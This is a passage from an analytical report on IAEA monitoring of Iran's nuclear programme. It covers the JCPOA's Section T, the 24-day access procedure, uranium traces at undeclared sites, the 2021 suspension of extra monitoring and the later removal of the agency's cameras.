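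The text supports the agency's position. Blanc cites the JCPOA itself, Resolution 2231 and the decision of the agency's board, all of which call for the agency to verify Iran's nuclear commitments in general, with no exception for Section T. Russia's reasoning would also have ruled out verifying other commitments, such as the ban in Section E on extracting plutonium from spent fuel. That section does not mention the agency either, yet the agency reported on Iran's compliance with it. In August 2017 the IAEA listed Section T among the commitments it was verifying, though it did not describe how.

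Iran's mission to the agency said the deal "does not oblige Iran to open its military sites to inspection", according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Protests to UN Nuclear Agency*. Annex I forbids requests aimed at interfering with military activities, but it does not exempt military sites. Its access procedure applies to any undeclared location where the agency suspects a breach. Blanc notes that Iran had let inspectors into military sites before, though not consistently.

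Amano's complaint about tools was harder to answer than Russia's complaint about authority. According to Blanc, senior agency staff wanted Iran to declare its past work and the equipment that Section T now covered, and wanted the parties to agree on technical specifications for that equipment. Blanc opposed both ideas because he expected any Iranian declaration to be incomplete and misleading, and thought specifications might let Iran work just below the thresholds. The Brookings commentary said a declaration would be valuable because inspectors could then visit the listed equipment regularly, but acknowledged that a country that wanted to cheat would work elsewhere.

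The parties had not settled the matter by November, when Amano was still asking for "greater clarity", according to the Washington Institute, a US think tank. In practice the agency relied on the Additional Protocol. Blanc says the agency expected the protocol to cover 90 to 95 percent of what Section T might require. The ban was formally permanent, but it lost most of its verification when Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

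### Access within 24 days

The deal had its own procedure for places that Iran had not declared, set out in paragraphs 74 to 78 of Annex I. If the agency suspected, for example, that Iran was testing detonation systems in a workshop, it would first explain its concern to Iran and ask for clarification. This step had no time limit. If the answer did not satisfy the agency, it could request access in writing, and a time limit would then apply.

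| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agency requests access and gives Iran its reasons and the relevant information |
| 1–14 | Iran and the agency try to agree on access or on another way to resolve the concern |
| 15–21 | If they fail, the members of the Joint Commission consult and advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight |
| 22–24 | Iran carries out the necessary steps |

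If the agency made its request on 1 March, Iran would have to resolve the concern by 25 March. It could propose an alternative to a visit, such as letting inspectors take samples outside the building, but the alternative had to let the agency verify that nothing forbidden was going on.

The Joint Commission's eight members were Iran, the six powers and the European Union. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had the five votes needed to override Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal in May 2018, the other four needed Russia or China to vote with them.

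Even a successful vote could not force Iran to let inspectors in. Hibbs and Persbo point out that the Joint Commission would only "advise" on the means of resolving the concern, and that all access in Iran depended on Iran's cooperation. If Iran refused, the other parties could start the snapback process, which Findlay says took 30 days once a party had complained to the Security Council. Iran could therefore have kept inspectors out for at least 54 days before sanctions returned.

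The agency appears never to have used the procedure. In March 2018 Amano said inspectors had been able to visit every location they needed to, according to UN News' *Collapse of Iran nuclear deal would be 'great loss'*. The agency visited three undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 under the Additional Protocol, which sets no deadline for resolving a refusal.

### Whether 24 days allows concealment

Some critics had wanted inspections "anytime, anywhere", and in April 2015 the US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, said he expected them. According to Hibbs and Persbo, administration officials later told reporters that unfettered inspections were possible only under military occupation. The critics objected that Iran could use the 24 days to clean up a site.

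Hibbs and Persbo replied that 24 days would not be long enough to remove the traces of nuclear material. Iran's treatment of four undeclared sites has since tested that claim. The table draws on the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and Albright, Burkhard and Stricker's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (2025).

| Site | What the agency thinks Iran did there | How Iran altered the site | What inspectors found |
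|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Processed uranium metal in 2003 for explosively driven neutron sources | Levelled it in 2003 and 2004 | Nothing they could sample, June 2004 |
| Varamin | Milled ore and converted uranium, 1999–2003 | Demolished most buildings in 2004 | Processed uranium, August 2020 |
| Marivan | Tested explosives in 2003 and planned a test with nuclear material | Cleared it between 2019 and 2021 | Processed uranium, August 2020 |
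| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment until 2018 | Scraped the ground from November 2018 | Several types of processed uranium, February 2019 |

Inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin 16 years after the demolition. Uranium decays too slowly to disappear in that time, and a single particle can be enough for a laboratory to analyse. At Turquzabad, about three months of scraping and landscaping also failed to remove the traces.

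Lavisan-Shian shows that a state can hide evidence from inspectors if it removes enough of a site. Iran levelled the site and would not let inspectors examine the rubble it had hauled away. But the work lasted from late 2003 into early 2004, longer than a smaller site would take to clear, and satellite images of it prompted the agency to ask for access.

The critics have a stronger case when the work involves no uranium. Laboratory staff could move cameras within 24 days and erase a simulation within an hour, so even a much shorter deadline would not have protected all the evidence of Section T work. Inspectors who visited the explosives test site at Marivan could not enter its control bunker, which Iran later demolished. They found uranium particles nearby but could not determine from them what Iran had tested there.

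Iran also delayed the agency at Marivan for longer than 24 days. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency first asked for access in 2019, and inspectors arrived in August 2020, at least seven months later. Meanwhile, Iran hurriedly razed part of the site, and the agency's board had to call on Iran to cooperate. The JCPOA procedure would have set a deadline, but by then the Western members no longer had the five votes needed.

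### What the agency pieced together

The agency had begun asking about the four sites in 2019, after reviewing all the information it held. That information included documents from what Albright and colleagues call Iran's Nuclear Archive, which describe the Amad Plan, a weapons programme from the early 2000s. Under the safeguards agreement, the agency was asking only whether Iran had used nuclear material without declaring it, and where that material was now.

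The agency answered some of its questions by linking the sites, concluding that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad and that Iran had moved some of them intact to an unknown place in 2018. Inspectors also found low-enriched uranium at Turquzabad containing U-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. Varamin could not account for this material because, as far as the agency could tell, it had handled only natural uranium.

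Another clue came from nuclear material accounting. In March 2022, inspectors verified 302.7 kg of natural uranium that Iran was dissolving at Isfahan, which did not match the amount Iran had declared. Iran corrected its records in 2024, which resolved the discrepancy at Isfahan but exposed one at the laboratory the material had come from. The agency found that uranium was missing from metal-making experiments done there between 1995 and 2000, and measurement error could not explain the loss. Iran called the calculation "not correct".

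According to Albright and colleagues, the agency linked this laboratory to Lavisan-Shian. It judged that the experiments had produced about 10 kg of undeclared uranium metal and that Iran had used some of it in neutron sources. The agency could not tell whether the rest was used up, mixed with declared material or still missing. The metal matters as evidence of weapon design work and of an error in Iran's declarations that lasted about two decades, although 10 kg of natural uranium is negligible as raw material for a bomb.

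The agency stopped investigating Lavisan-Shian in January 2022 because it did not expect to learn more. It stopped investigating Marivan in 2023, after Iran offered a possible explanation for the particles found there. It did not change its view of what had happened at either site, and its investigations of Varamin and Turquzabad remained open. The board censured Iran over the investigation in June 2022, and Iran responded by having the agency's JCPOA cameras removed.

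### Old work and claims of recent work

In November 2024 the board asked for a full assessment, which the agency delivered on 31 May 2025. The agency concluded that three sites, and possibly others, had belonged to "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran ran until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). Albright and colleagues identify the three sites as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, and say that four of the explosive tests at Marivan used full-scale implosion systems.

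The weapon-related work the agency described at these sites was more than 20 years old. The concealment was more recent, since Iran moved containers in 2018 and was still clearing Marivan in 2021. The missing material was still a problem in 2025, when Grossi told the board on 9 June that the agency could not determine whether it remained outside safeguards (IAEA, 2025).

The same assessment found "no credible indications" that such a programme was still running, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* stresses. US intelligence agencies had reached a similar view. They judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, and an assessment Findlay quotes in 2024 says Iran was "currently not undertaking the key nuclear weapons-development activities" for a testable device. But by May 2025 the IAEA had gone more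 than four years without complementary access, so its inspectors had little chance of finding new design work at an undeclared site.

Albright and colleagues dispute that Iran's nuclear weapons effort ended in 2003. They say it continued on a smaller scale and was better disguised, and they cite the secret construction of Fordow, which they describe as originally part of the Amad Plan. Fordow shows that Iran kept building a hidden enrichment plant after 2003, but it is not evidence of later work on a weapon design.

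Other claims have relied on Iran's record of deception. In October 2017 the US senator Tom Cotton said that if Iran had no covert nuclear programme, it would be the first time in a generation. The Brookings commentary called this kind of reasoning "inference becoming evidence". That record is a good reason to look harder, but it cannot show what Iran is doing now.

### Iran's answers

Iran denies that it had undeclared nuclear material or activities at any of the sites. In its reply of 3 June 2025, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it gives an innocent explanation for each one. Iran says Varamin extracted sodium sulphate until 2004, when this stopped being profitable. It says the Marivan test site was a disused mine where workers disposed of old munitions, and that scrap collectors demolished an abandoned building nearby. It describes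 Turquzabad as a warehouse district where a tenant tidied up the land before returning it, and says the city needed the land at Lavisan-Shian for a road.

None of this accounts for the uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad, which Iran attributes to sabotage. Iran told the agency in June 2023 that it had exhausted its efforts to find the source of the particles, but in 2025 it said its security services had found new clues. Saboteurs could in principle have scattered uranium at both places, but they would have needed several types, including some enriched to as much as 18 percent, which Iran says neither it nor the agency can explain. Iran offered to supply more documents on the alleged sabotage network.

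Iran also objects that the agency relied on forged documents and photographs from Israel, a hostile state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This objection is stronger for the explosive tests at Marivan, where the evidence included photographs, than for the uranium, which the agency's own inspectors collected.

Iran says the board closed the whole subject in December 2015, when it ended an earlier investigation into possible weapons work. The Arms Control Association finds this unconvincing because the agency still has to account for nuclear material, no matter how old it is. Iran could have answered the agency's questions about the material without admitting that it once had a weapons programme.

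### The non-compliance finding

On 12 June 2025 the board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, the first such finding in nearly two decades. The preamble to the IAEA (2025) resolution cites Iran's failure to cooperate, its clean-up of sites and its lack of credible explanations for the uranium.

The finding did not mean that Iran was building a bomb. Alvira explains in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that non-compliance has no agreed definition and that the agency does not have to prove a weapons programme. Inspectors and other staff make the technical assessment, and the board, made up of governments, then decides whether a state is in breach. Iran called the process political and blamed the United States, Britain, France and Germany, which had sponsored earlier resolutions against it.

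Israel attacked Iran the next day and, according to reports Alvira mentions, used the resolution as a justification. The resolution did not send the case to the Security Council. Diplomats said a referral would require a second vote, as it had in 2006, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

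## The February 2021 suspension and the stored camera recordings

Iran stopped most of the JCPOA's monitoring on 23 February 2021 because of US sanctions rather than anything inspectors had found. The IAEA's cameras kept running for about 15 more months, but Iran would not let the agency see the recordings unless the sanctions ended. When the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, inspectors had been without most of the deal's monitoring for more than four years.

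### Breaking the limits while the cameras ran

President Donald Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that the United States would leave what he called the "worst deal ever". His government then began a campaign of "maximum pressure" with a list of demands, many of which, Findlay notes, had nothing to do with nuclear work. The other parties, including Iran, stayed in the deal. Iran largely kept to its limits for another year, presumably hoping that the Europeans could bring the Americans back.

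On 8 May 2019, a year after Trump's announcement, Iran's Supreme National Security Council ordered a halt to some of the country's JCPOA measures. President Hassan Rouhani gave the remaining parties 60 days to protect Iran's economy from the sanctions. Iran then abandoned the limits one by one.

| Date | Limit that Iran exceeded or dropped |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Stock of enriched uranium |
| 8 July 2019 | Enrichment level of 3.67 percent |
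| September 2019 | Research with advanced centrifuges |
| November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow |
| 5 January 2020 | All remaining operational limits, including the number of centrifuges |

Iran called the last of these its "fifth step". It came two days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, but a foreign ministry spokesman said the government had already decided on it. In the same announcement, Iran promised to keep cooperating with the agency "as in the past".

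Iran kept that promise for another year. Inspectors confirmed that Fordow was enriching to 20 percent on 4 January 2021, the day it started. On 8 February they verified 3.6 grams of uranium metal that a laboratory at Isfahan had made two days earlier. A week later they estimated Iran's enriched uranium at 2,967.8 kg, nearly 15 times the deal's limit, according to the agency report that the UN Security Council circulated that March.

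Monitoring suited Iran at this stage. Findlay describes the breaches as calibrated to put pressure on the Europeans, and such pressure works best if other governments know the extent of the breaches and believe Iran can reverse them. Those governments could learn the extent from the inspectors' figures, which also made a reversal more plausible.

### The law of December 2020

In late November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian nuclear scientist. Iran blamed Israel. On 29 November, 232 of the 246 members present in parliament voted to fast-track a "Strategic Action" bill aimed at lifting the sanctions, according to the Iranian news agency Tasnim's *Iranian MPs Discuss Bill on Strategic Action for Lifting of Sanctions* (2020). The Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, approved the bill on 2 December. The speaker sent it to the government the same day, according to NIAC's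 English translation, *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*.

Article 1 required Iran's atomic energy organisation to produce and store at least 120 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. Kazem Gharib Abadi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, explained Article 6 to the board on 4 March 2021 (Gharib Abadi, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Kazem Gharib Abadi, Resident Representative to the IAEA*). The article gave the other parties two months from the law's entry into force to normalise banking with Iran completely and remove every barrier to its oil exports. If they failed, the government had to stop all monitoring that went beyond the safeguards agreement.

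Rouhani's government did not want the law. Rouhani called the bill "detrimental to the process of diplomatic activities", according to the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation. He later told journalists that parliament wanted to get the sanctions lifted, and that whether the law would achieve this was "another matter" (Iran Watch's *Dr. Rouhani in a Press Conference with Domestic and International Journalists (Excerpts)*).

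Iran's government, which until then had chosen each step and its timing, now had a deadline. The agency could do nothing about it because it had no say over sanctions. The Europeans could not lift American sanctions either; only the US government could. Joe Biden, who had said he was ready to revive the deal, did not take office until 20 January 2021.

Nine days later, Iran sent the agency a note on the law (IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021)). Grossi replied on 11 February, offering to come to Tehran and warning that without the extra measures the agency might be unable to report the facts about Iran's programme, or to recover enough knowledge to resume its work later.

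### What stopped and what continued

In a letter of 15 February 2021, Iran announced that it would stop eight kinds of "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February. The letter listed the measures only by heading. The right-hand column below matches each heading with losses that the IAEA reported on 31 May.

| Heading in Iran's letter | What the agency lost |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Updated declarations and visits to undeclared places |
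| Modified Code 3.1 | Early design information on new plants |
| Modern technologies and long-term presence | Data from the enrichment monitor, electronic seals and other instruments |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Information on production, purchases and deliveries to Isfahan |
| Enrichment | Checks on uranium still inside the cascades |
| Access under the JCPOA | Daily access on request at Natanz and Fordow |
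| Verification of the voluntary measures | Checks on heavy water, stored centrifuges and centrifuge tests |
| Centrifuge component manufacturing | Declarations and counts of rotor tubes, bellows and assembled rotors |

Grossi objected at once to the second item, which the agency regards as binding, and pointed out that the safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending it. Iran answered that it had no plans for a new nuclear facility in the near future and was willing to look for a solution.

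The safeguards agreement remained in force, and Iran promised to apply it "fully and without limitation". Inspectors still visited all three enrichment plants regularly, though they could no longer get daily access on request. They could see which cascades were installed and which were running, weigh cylinders of UF6, take samples and carry out the yearly inventory. Gharib Abadi told reporters that unannounced inspections also fell under the safeguards agreement (Iran Watch's *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol*). Iran also kept issuing long-term visas and providing offices, although its letter had listed the agency's long-term presence among the measures it was ending.

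These ordinary powers were enough for inspectors to detect Iran's most serious step yet. Iran told the agency in mid-April that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, and inspectors verified on 17 April that it had begun. Samples they took five days later showed enrichment of up to 63 percent, which Iran attributed to fluctuations in the process. In the three months after the suspension, the agency sent its board twelve updates on new developments, compared with eleven in the three months before.

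The uranium accounts became less exact because inspectors could now verify enriched gas only after the operator had removed it from the process, and had to rely on estimates for the rest. The figures below add up those in the agency's May and September 2021 reports. They are in kilograms of UF6 and cover mid-February to late August 2021, except those for the 60 percent material, which start in mid-April.

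| Product | Produced, partly Iran's estimate | Verified by inspectors | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 percent, Fuel Enrichment Plant | 1,082.6 | 418.8 | 39 percent |
| Up to 20 percent, Fordow | 122.5 | 97.0 | 79 percent |
| Up to 60 percent, pilot plant | 14.9 | 12.9 | 87 percent |

The unverified gas was not missing. Some was still in the pipes, and inspectors could check the balance at the next yearly inventory. They had also verified most of the material of greatest concern. By the end of August, Iran had about 10 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, roughly a quarter of a significant quantity.

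The agency had much less information about activities that did not involve enriched uranium. It could not determine how many rotors or how much ore concentrate Iran was producing. For the heavy-water plant, it relied on commercial satellite images, which indicated that the plant was probably running but not how much heavy water it produced.

### How the recordings were stored

On 21 February, two days before the deadline, Grossi reached an agreement in Tehran with Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. They called it a "temporary bilateral technical understanding" and set it to last up to three months. The new law ended the agency's monitoring beyond the safeguards agreement, so they agreed to separate collecting the data from looking at it.

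A confidential annex listed the places and the equipment. Grossi later said it covered cameras, flow meters and online enrichment monitors, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding until 24 June* (2021). The agency's reports show roughly what this equipment monitored: the stored centrifuges, the places where Iran tested centrifuges and made rotors, the production of ore concentrate, and the heavy-water plant. Iran also agreed to keep its own records of some activities, which the agency could compare with the equipment's data if it ever obtained both.

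The published joint statement did not mention sanctions or erasure. Iran's atomic energy organisation set out those terms in a separate statement the same day, reported in Press TV's *Iran, IAEA reach 'temporary bilateral technical understanding'* (2021). It said the data would be "exclusively kept in Iran". Iran would hand the data over if the United States fully removed its sanctions within three months, and would otherwise "erase them forever". Grossi confirmed in May that he and Iran had agreed on erasure in February. Salehi said that the cameras would also come down (IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021)).

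Gharib Abadi's version to the board added the condition that, even after the sanctions had ended, the agency could review the data only "once and if Iran decides" to resume its commitments.

Iran and the agency also described the custody differently. Grossi said the data stayed "under the custody of the Agency at every site", while Iran stressed that it stayed in Iran. Both were right, because the agency had sealed the storage media but they were in Iranian buildings. Inspectors could later tell from the seals whether anyone had opened the media, but the seals would not stop Iran from taking them away.

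Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, played down the change. In a news report carried by SpaceWar, he said the agency had never received the data in real time but had collected it daily or weekly. That agrees with what is known about the cameras and monitors, which sent nothing directly to Vienna. But inspectors who collected pictures every week would find out about a missing centrifuge within days, while under the new arrangement they might never find out.

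### Extension, lapse and new storage media

The three months ended on 24 May 2021 with the sanctions still in place. Grossi announced that day that he and Salehi had agreed on one more month. Iran would keep the existing data, and the equipment would go on recording until 24 June.

Iran described the same agreement differently. In a letter of 28 May, it told the agency that the understanding had expired and that it had decided not to extend it, but also not to erase the recordings for up to a month. According to the IAEA's summary of the letter, Iran presented the extra month as a favour that covered only data already recorded. An Iranian official had told local media that the extension came with conditions. Grossi denied this, saying "there are no conditions. Absolutely not."

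On 17 June Grossi wrote to ask what would happen after 24 June. He got no answer, and the extension lapsed (IAEA). Iranian officials then told the agency informally that the equipment was still running and the data still being stored. For most of that summer, the agency had no better evidence that its cameras were switched on.

The equipment could not run indefinitely. Grossi told Iran in August that the agency's standard practice was to service monitoring equipment at least every three months unless the equipment regularly sent data to Vienna. Inspectors had last had access around 24 May, so the three months ended around 24 August. On 7 September the IAEA reported that its confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge had "significantly further declined".

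Iran's new government let inspectors back to the equipment just before the cameras ran out of storage, if they still had the four months' worth that the agency had given them in 2020. On 12 September Grossi and Mohammad Eslami, Salehi's successor, agreed that inspectors could service the "identified equipment" and replace the storage media. Iran would keep the old media under two seals, one from the agency and one from its own atomic energy organisation (IAEA). Neither side could now get to the recordings without the other noticing. Inspectors did the work from 20 to 22 September everywhere except a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, where Iran refused them access (IAEA).

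The September statement included no end date and no mention of erasing the recordings. In March 2022, as Findlay reports, Grossi told the board that the agency's "understanding" was still that Iran would store the data and release it if Iran resumed its commitments. Iran did not resume them, and three months later it had the agency remove the equipment.

### What unseen recordings are worth

In February 2021, Iran let the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras keep running but said it would withhold the recordings until US sanctions were lifted. If the dispute were settled, inspectors could review the recordings and look for any diversion of nuclear material or equipment, though too late to stop it. If it were never settled, they might never learn that a diversion had taken place.

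The recordings would have let inspectors work out how many centrifuges Iran had made. Suppose Iran had 1,000 rotors on 23 February 2021 and the cameras recorded workers making another 600. If inspectors later found 1,500, and the recordings showed nobody scrapping or installing any, they would know that 100 were missing. Without the recordings, Iran could say it had made only 500, and the numbers would match. This is what Grossi meant when he said the understanding would let the agency "reconstruct what may have been happening". He called it a stop-gap to avoid "flying completely blind".

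Reviewing the stored pictures would have been slow. At 200,000 pictures a day, the cameras would have taken about 42 million between the suspension and the end of the servicing in September. Even after software had picked out the ones that showed movement, inspectors would have had to match them with Iran's records for each site.

The recordings provided no warning in the meantime. If Iran had taken 500 centrifuges out of storage at Natanz in March 2021, the electronic seals would have logged the opening and the cameras would have photographed the crates, but nobody outside Iran could have seen those records. Governments that wanted to react before a secret plant started up would have needed the information in March, and waiting for a diplomatic settlement would have been too late. Inspectors were still weighing the declared uranium, so the delay mattered most for centrifuges and ore.

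Stored data can also discourage cheating, but only if the host expects to hand it over. While Iran's leaders thought they might return to the deal, they had a reason not to cheat in view of the cameras. If they had wanted to hide something, they could have let the talks fail and erased the recordings. Under ordinary surveillance, a missing recording is suspicious and the operator has to explain it. Here the agency had accepted in advance that erasure would be the normal result of continued sanctions, so a blank disk would not have been evidence of cheating.

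Encryption and seals could not stop Iran from destroying the recordings or keeping them. An encrypted copy in Vienna that the agency could open only with Iran's consent would have been safe from destruction, but Iran was unlikely to let the data leave the country. Gharib Abadi had written to Grossi on 4 February with 13 proposals for better protection of confidential information, and told the board that leaks exposed Iran to industrial damage and security threats.

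Erasing the recordings would have hurt Iran too. Grossi warned in June 2021 that without the complete data the agency could not re-establish continuity of knowledge. If Iran then wanted its sanctions relief back, it would have had no good way to show that it had not secretly built centrifuges. That may be why Iran let the deadlines in May and June pass without announcing that it had erased anything.

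### Iran's legal case and the replies to it

The deal's preface promised "the comprehensive lifting" of UN sanctions and of national sanctions related to the nuclear programme (*Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). In September 2021 Gharib Abadi told the board that this was the "essential basis of Iran's consent", that the United States had destroyed that basis, and that the Europeans had failed to make up for the loss (GharibAbadi, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Kazem GharibAbadi*). Iran therefore argued that it was using its rights under paragraphs 26 and 36.

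Paragraph 26, which contains Iran's warning about renewed sanctions, supports Iran's case better than the other paragraph does, because the United States had certainly renewed them. The commitments Iran had threatened to drop included the extra monitoring as well as the limits on enrichment. But the paragraph records what Iran said it would do and contains no statement that the other parties accepted it.

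Under paragraph 36, a party with a complaint may stop performing its commitments, but only after taking the complaint through the Joint Commission and giving the others a chance to resolve it. Britain, France and Germany said in January 2020 that Iran had never triggered this procedure and had no legal grounds for reducing its compliance, while Iran maintained that it had triggered the procedure.

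Findlay argues that the monitoring was not voluntary. In his view, the Security Council adopted all of Resolution 2231 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made every provision mandatory, and the word "voluntary" was there to let Iran save face. His argument is hard to defend for the monitoring measures because the resolution uses softer wording about the deal itself.

The recordings had an even weaker legal basis. Gharib Abadi called them "a political decision by Iran" to help the talks, and said the agency should not consider them "one of its entitlements". Grossi replied that because the understanding was bilateral, both sides should agree on whether to continue or end it. He had no stronger rule to cite, and Iran let the understanding lapse without answering him.

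Western governments responded mostly in political terms. When the law passed, Britain, France and Germany said that Iran "must not implement these steps" if it was serious about diplomacy. Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, called the law the regime's "latest ploy" to intimidate the world with its nuclear programme (The Iran Primer's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*). Biden wanted Iran to return to its commitments first, while Zarif said Iran would return as soon as the others did. The US and Iran both said they wanted the old deal back, but the recordings stayed locked up while they argued about who should act first.

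### What caused the suspension

Gharib Abadi called the US withdrawal and the renewed sanctions "the sole cause of all these problems". The record supports much of this. Iran kept to its main limits while the United States was in the deal and for a year afterwards. The only condition in Article 6 was relief from sanctions, so such a law would have had no obvious purpose if the sanctions had stayed off.

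The killing of Fakhrizadeh and the arrival of a new American president explain why Iran restricted inspections when it did better than the US withdrawal does. Monitoring continued for 33 months after the withdrawal, and Iran was already breaking the deal's limits for the last 19 of them. Parliament set a short deadline, over the objections of Iran's president, at a time when Washington might be willing to make concessions. Gharib Abadi described the three months of stored data as "a new window of opportunity" for the other side, which suggests that Iran was using it as a negotiating offer.

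In 2006, before there was a nuclear deal for the United States to leave, Iran also responded to pressure by cutting the inspections it considered optional. The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 4 February. Two days later Iran said it would stop applying the Additional Protocol and other inspection measures that were not legally binding, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran, 1967-2023* (2023).

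Iran's commitments under the deal were voluntary, which helps to explain what it cut. In 2021 it dropped nearly all the measures that went beyond its safeguards agreement and kept nearly all those the agreement required, with Code 3.1 as the main exception. If Iran had ratified the Additional Protocol, dropping it would have broken a binding agreement, so visits to undeclared sites might have continued. Ratification would not have guaranteed those visits, because after the bombing in June 2025 Iran also kept inspectors away from sites that the binding safeguards agreement required it to open.

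## The lost record of centrifuge production, 2021 to 2022

The stored recordings could have shown how many centrifuges Iran made after February 2021 only if the cameras had kept running in every workshop. After an attack in June 2021, a key workshop at Karaj had no cameras for about six months. In June 2022, Iran had the agency remove every camera it had installed for the JCPOA.

### The attack on the Karaj workshop

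A workshop at Karaj, about 40 km north-west of Tehran, made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, and the agency had four cameras in it. After an attack on the site on 23 June 2021, Iran blamed Israel and removed all four cameras.

The IAEA says it asked to check the cameras on 9 July and again on 12 August, but Iran did not reply until 30 August. Inspectors saw the cameras on 4 September, at a site of Iran's atomic energy organisation. One was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three of the cameras and sealed the media without examining the contents. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were not in the wreckage that Iran showed the inspectors.

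An Iranian official said the attack had also destroyed the storage device, according to Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site*. Grossi doubted this. Business Recorder quoted him as saying, "It's very strange that it disappears."

The missing device mattered less than the lack of any cameras after the attack, which left the workshop's activity unrecorded from 23 June to the end of December. The device probably held no more than four months of pictures, because inspectors had not been to Karaj since February, according to *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (Davenport, 2021). The other three cameras may also have photographed much of the same work.

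Iran gave several reasons for keeping new cameras out. Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, said the other parties to the deal had not kept their commitments, "so there were no necessity for the cameras' existence" (iNFOnews). In a letter of 28 October, Iran said it had no legal duty to allow replacements and was investigating whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras. Grossi called that idea "absurd". Iran turned inspectors away from the workshop on 26 September and twice in October.

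According to Davenport, officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had meanwhile resumed production at Karaj and made parts for about 170 centrifuges between August and mid-November. The agency could not confirm this. In November Iran also started up a cascade of 166 advanced IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, and Grossi said it would be "a logical conclusion" that they came from Karaj. The two numbers are close, but some of the parts may have gone to Natanz, where Iran had also installed new centrifuges.

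The United States threatened to call a special meeting of the agency's board if Iran did not give way by the end of the year. On 15 December, Grossi and Eslami reached an agreement (IAEA). Under it, the agency would let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera on 19 December, with inspectors present, and would install new cameras at Karaj before the end of the month. The agency installed the cameras on schedule, according to *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022).

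The agreement addressed Iran's suspicion of the cameras but did not explain the missing storage device. Grossi said the new cameras would help the agency "put the story back together". But they could not show what had happened in the previous six months, so inspectors would have had to rely on Iran's records for that period.

### The move to Isfahan and Natanz

The new cameras at Karaj ran for only about three weeks. On 19 January 2022, Iran told the agency that it would make rotor tubes and bellows at Isfahan instead. Inspectors sealed all the production machines at Karaj on 22 January, removed the cameras, and installed others at Isfahan two days later.

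On 4 April Iran said it had moved the sealed machines from Karaj to Natanz. Inspectors went there the same day and found the seals still in place, which showed that nobody had used the machines since January (IAEA). More than two months after installing cameras at Isfahan, the agency still could not confirm whether production had begun there, because Iran was withholding the recordings.

Inspectors installed cameras at the new Natanz workshop on 12 April and removed the seals. Iran said production would start the next day (IAEA). The workshop was underground in the Fuel Enrichment Plant, which Iran had previously used only for enrichment (Murphy, 2022, *Iran Moves Centrifuge-Parts Workshop Underground At Natanz, IAEA Says*). A likely reason for choosing this site was to protect the workshop from another attack like the one on Karaj.

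The moves may also have increased the number of centrifuges Iran could make. Any parts that Isfahan produced before mid-April came from other machines, because those from Karaj were under seal. Once the Karaj machines were running at Natanz, Iran could make parts at both Isfahan and Natanz. Estimates based on Karaj's 2021 output could therefore have been too low.

### The removals of June 2022

On 8 June 2022 the agency's board voted 30 to 2, with three abstentions, to censure Iran over the uranium found at undeclared sites (The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*). In a letter dated the same day, Iran told the agency that monitoring equipment beyond what the safeguards agreement required would be removed.

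Inspectors began on 9 June by removing the cameras at two centrifuge workshops in Isfahan and at a research centre in Tehran where Iran made and tested advanced rotors. On 10 June they removed the online enrichment monitor (OLEM) at Natanz and the cameras that monitored the stored centrifuges. By the end of 11 June they had also removed a flow meter and the equipment that monitored ore concentrate production. They removed 27 cameras in all and stored the equipment at each location under the agency's seals. About 40 other cameras stayed because they were part of ordinary safeguards, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

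The IAEA's account places the flow meter in the heavy-water plant at Khondab, and Iran's letter, which the agency quoted on 9 June, also placed it in the heavy-water plant. Press reports differed on its location. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* described it, together with OLEM, as a device that monitored uranium gas in the pipes of enrichment plants.

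The flow meter therefore measured heavy water. Removing it ended the only continuous record of heavy-water production, but did not affect what inspectors knew about how much uranium was passing through the centrifuges.

Iran went on removing restrictions on its centrifuge equipment that summer. On 29 August, at Iran's request, inspectors unsealed a flow-forming machine that it had once used to make centrifuge parts (IAEA). They had sealed the machine in December 2021. By August, the agency had no cameras left to monitor what Iran made with it.

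### What "three to four weeks" meant

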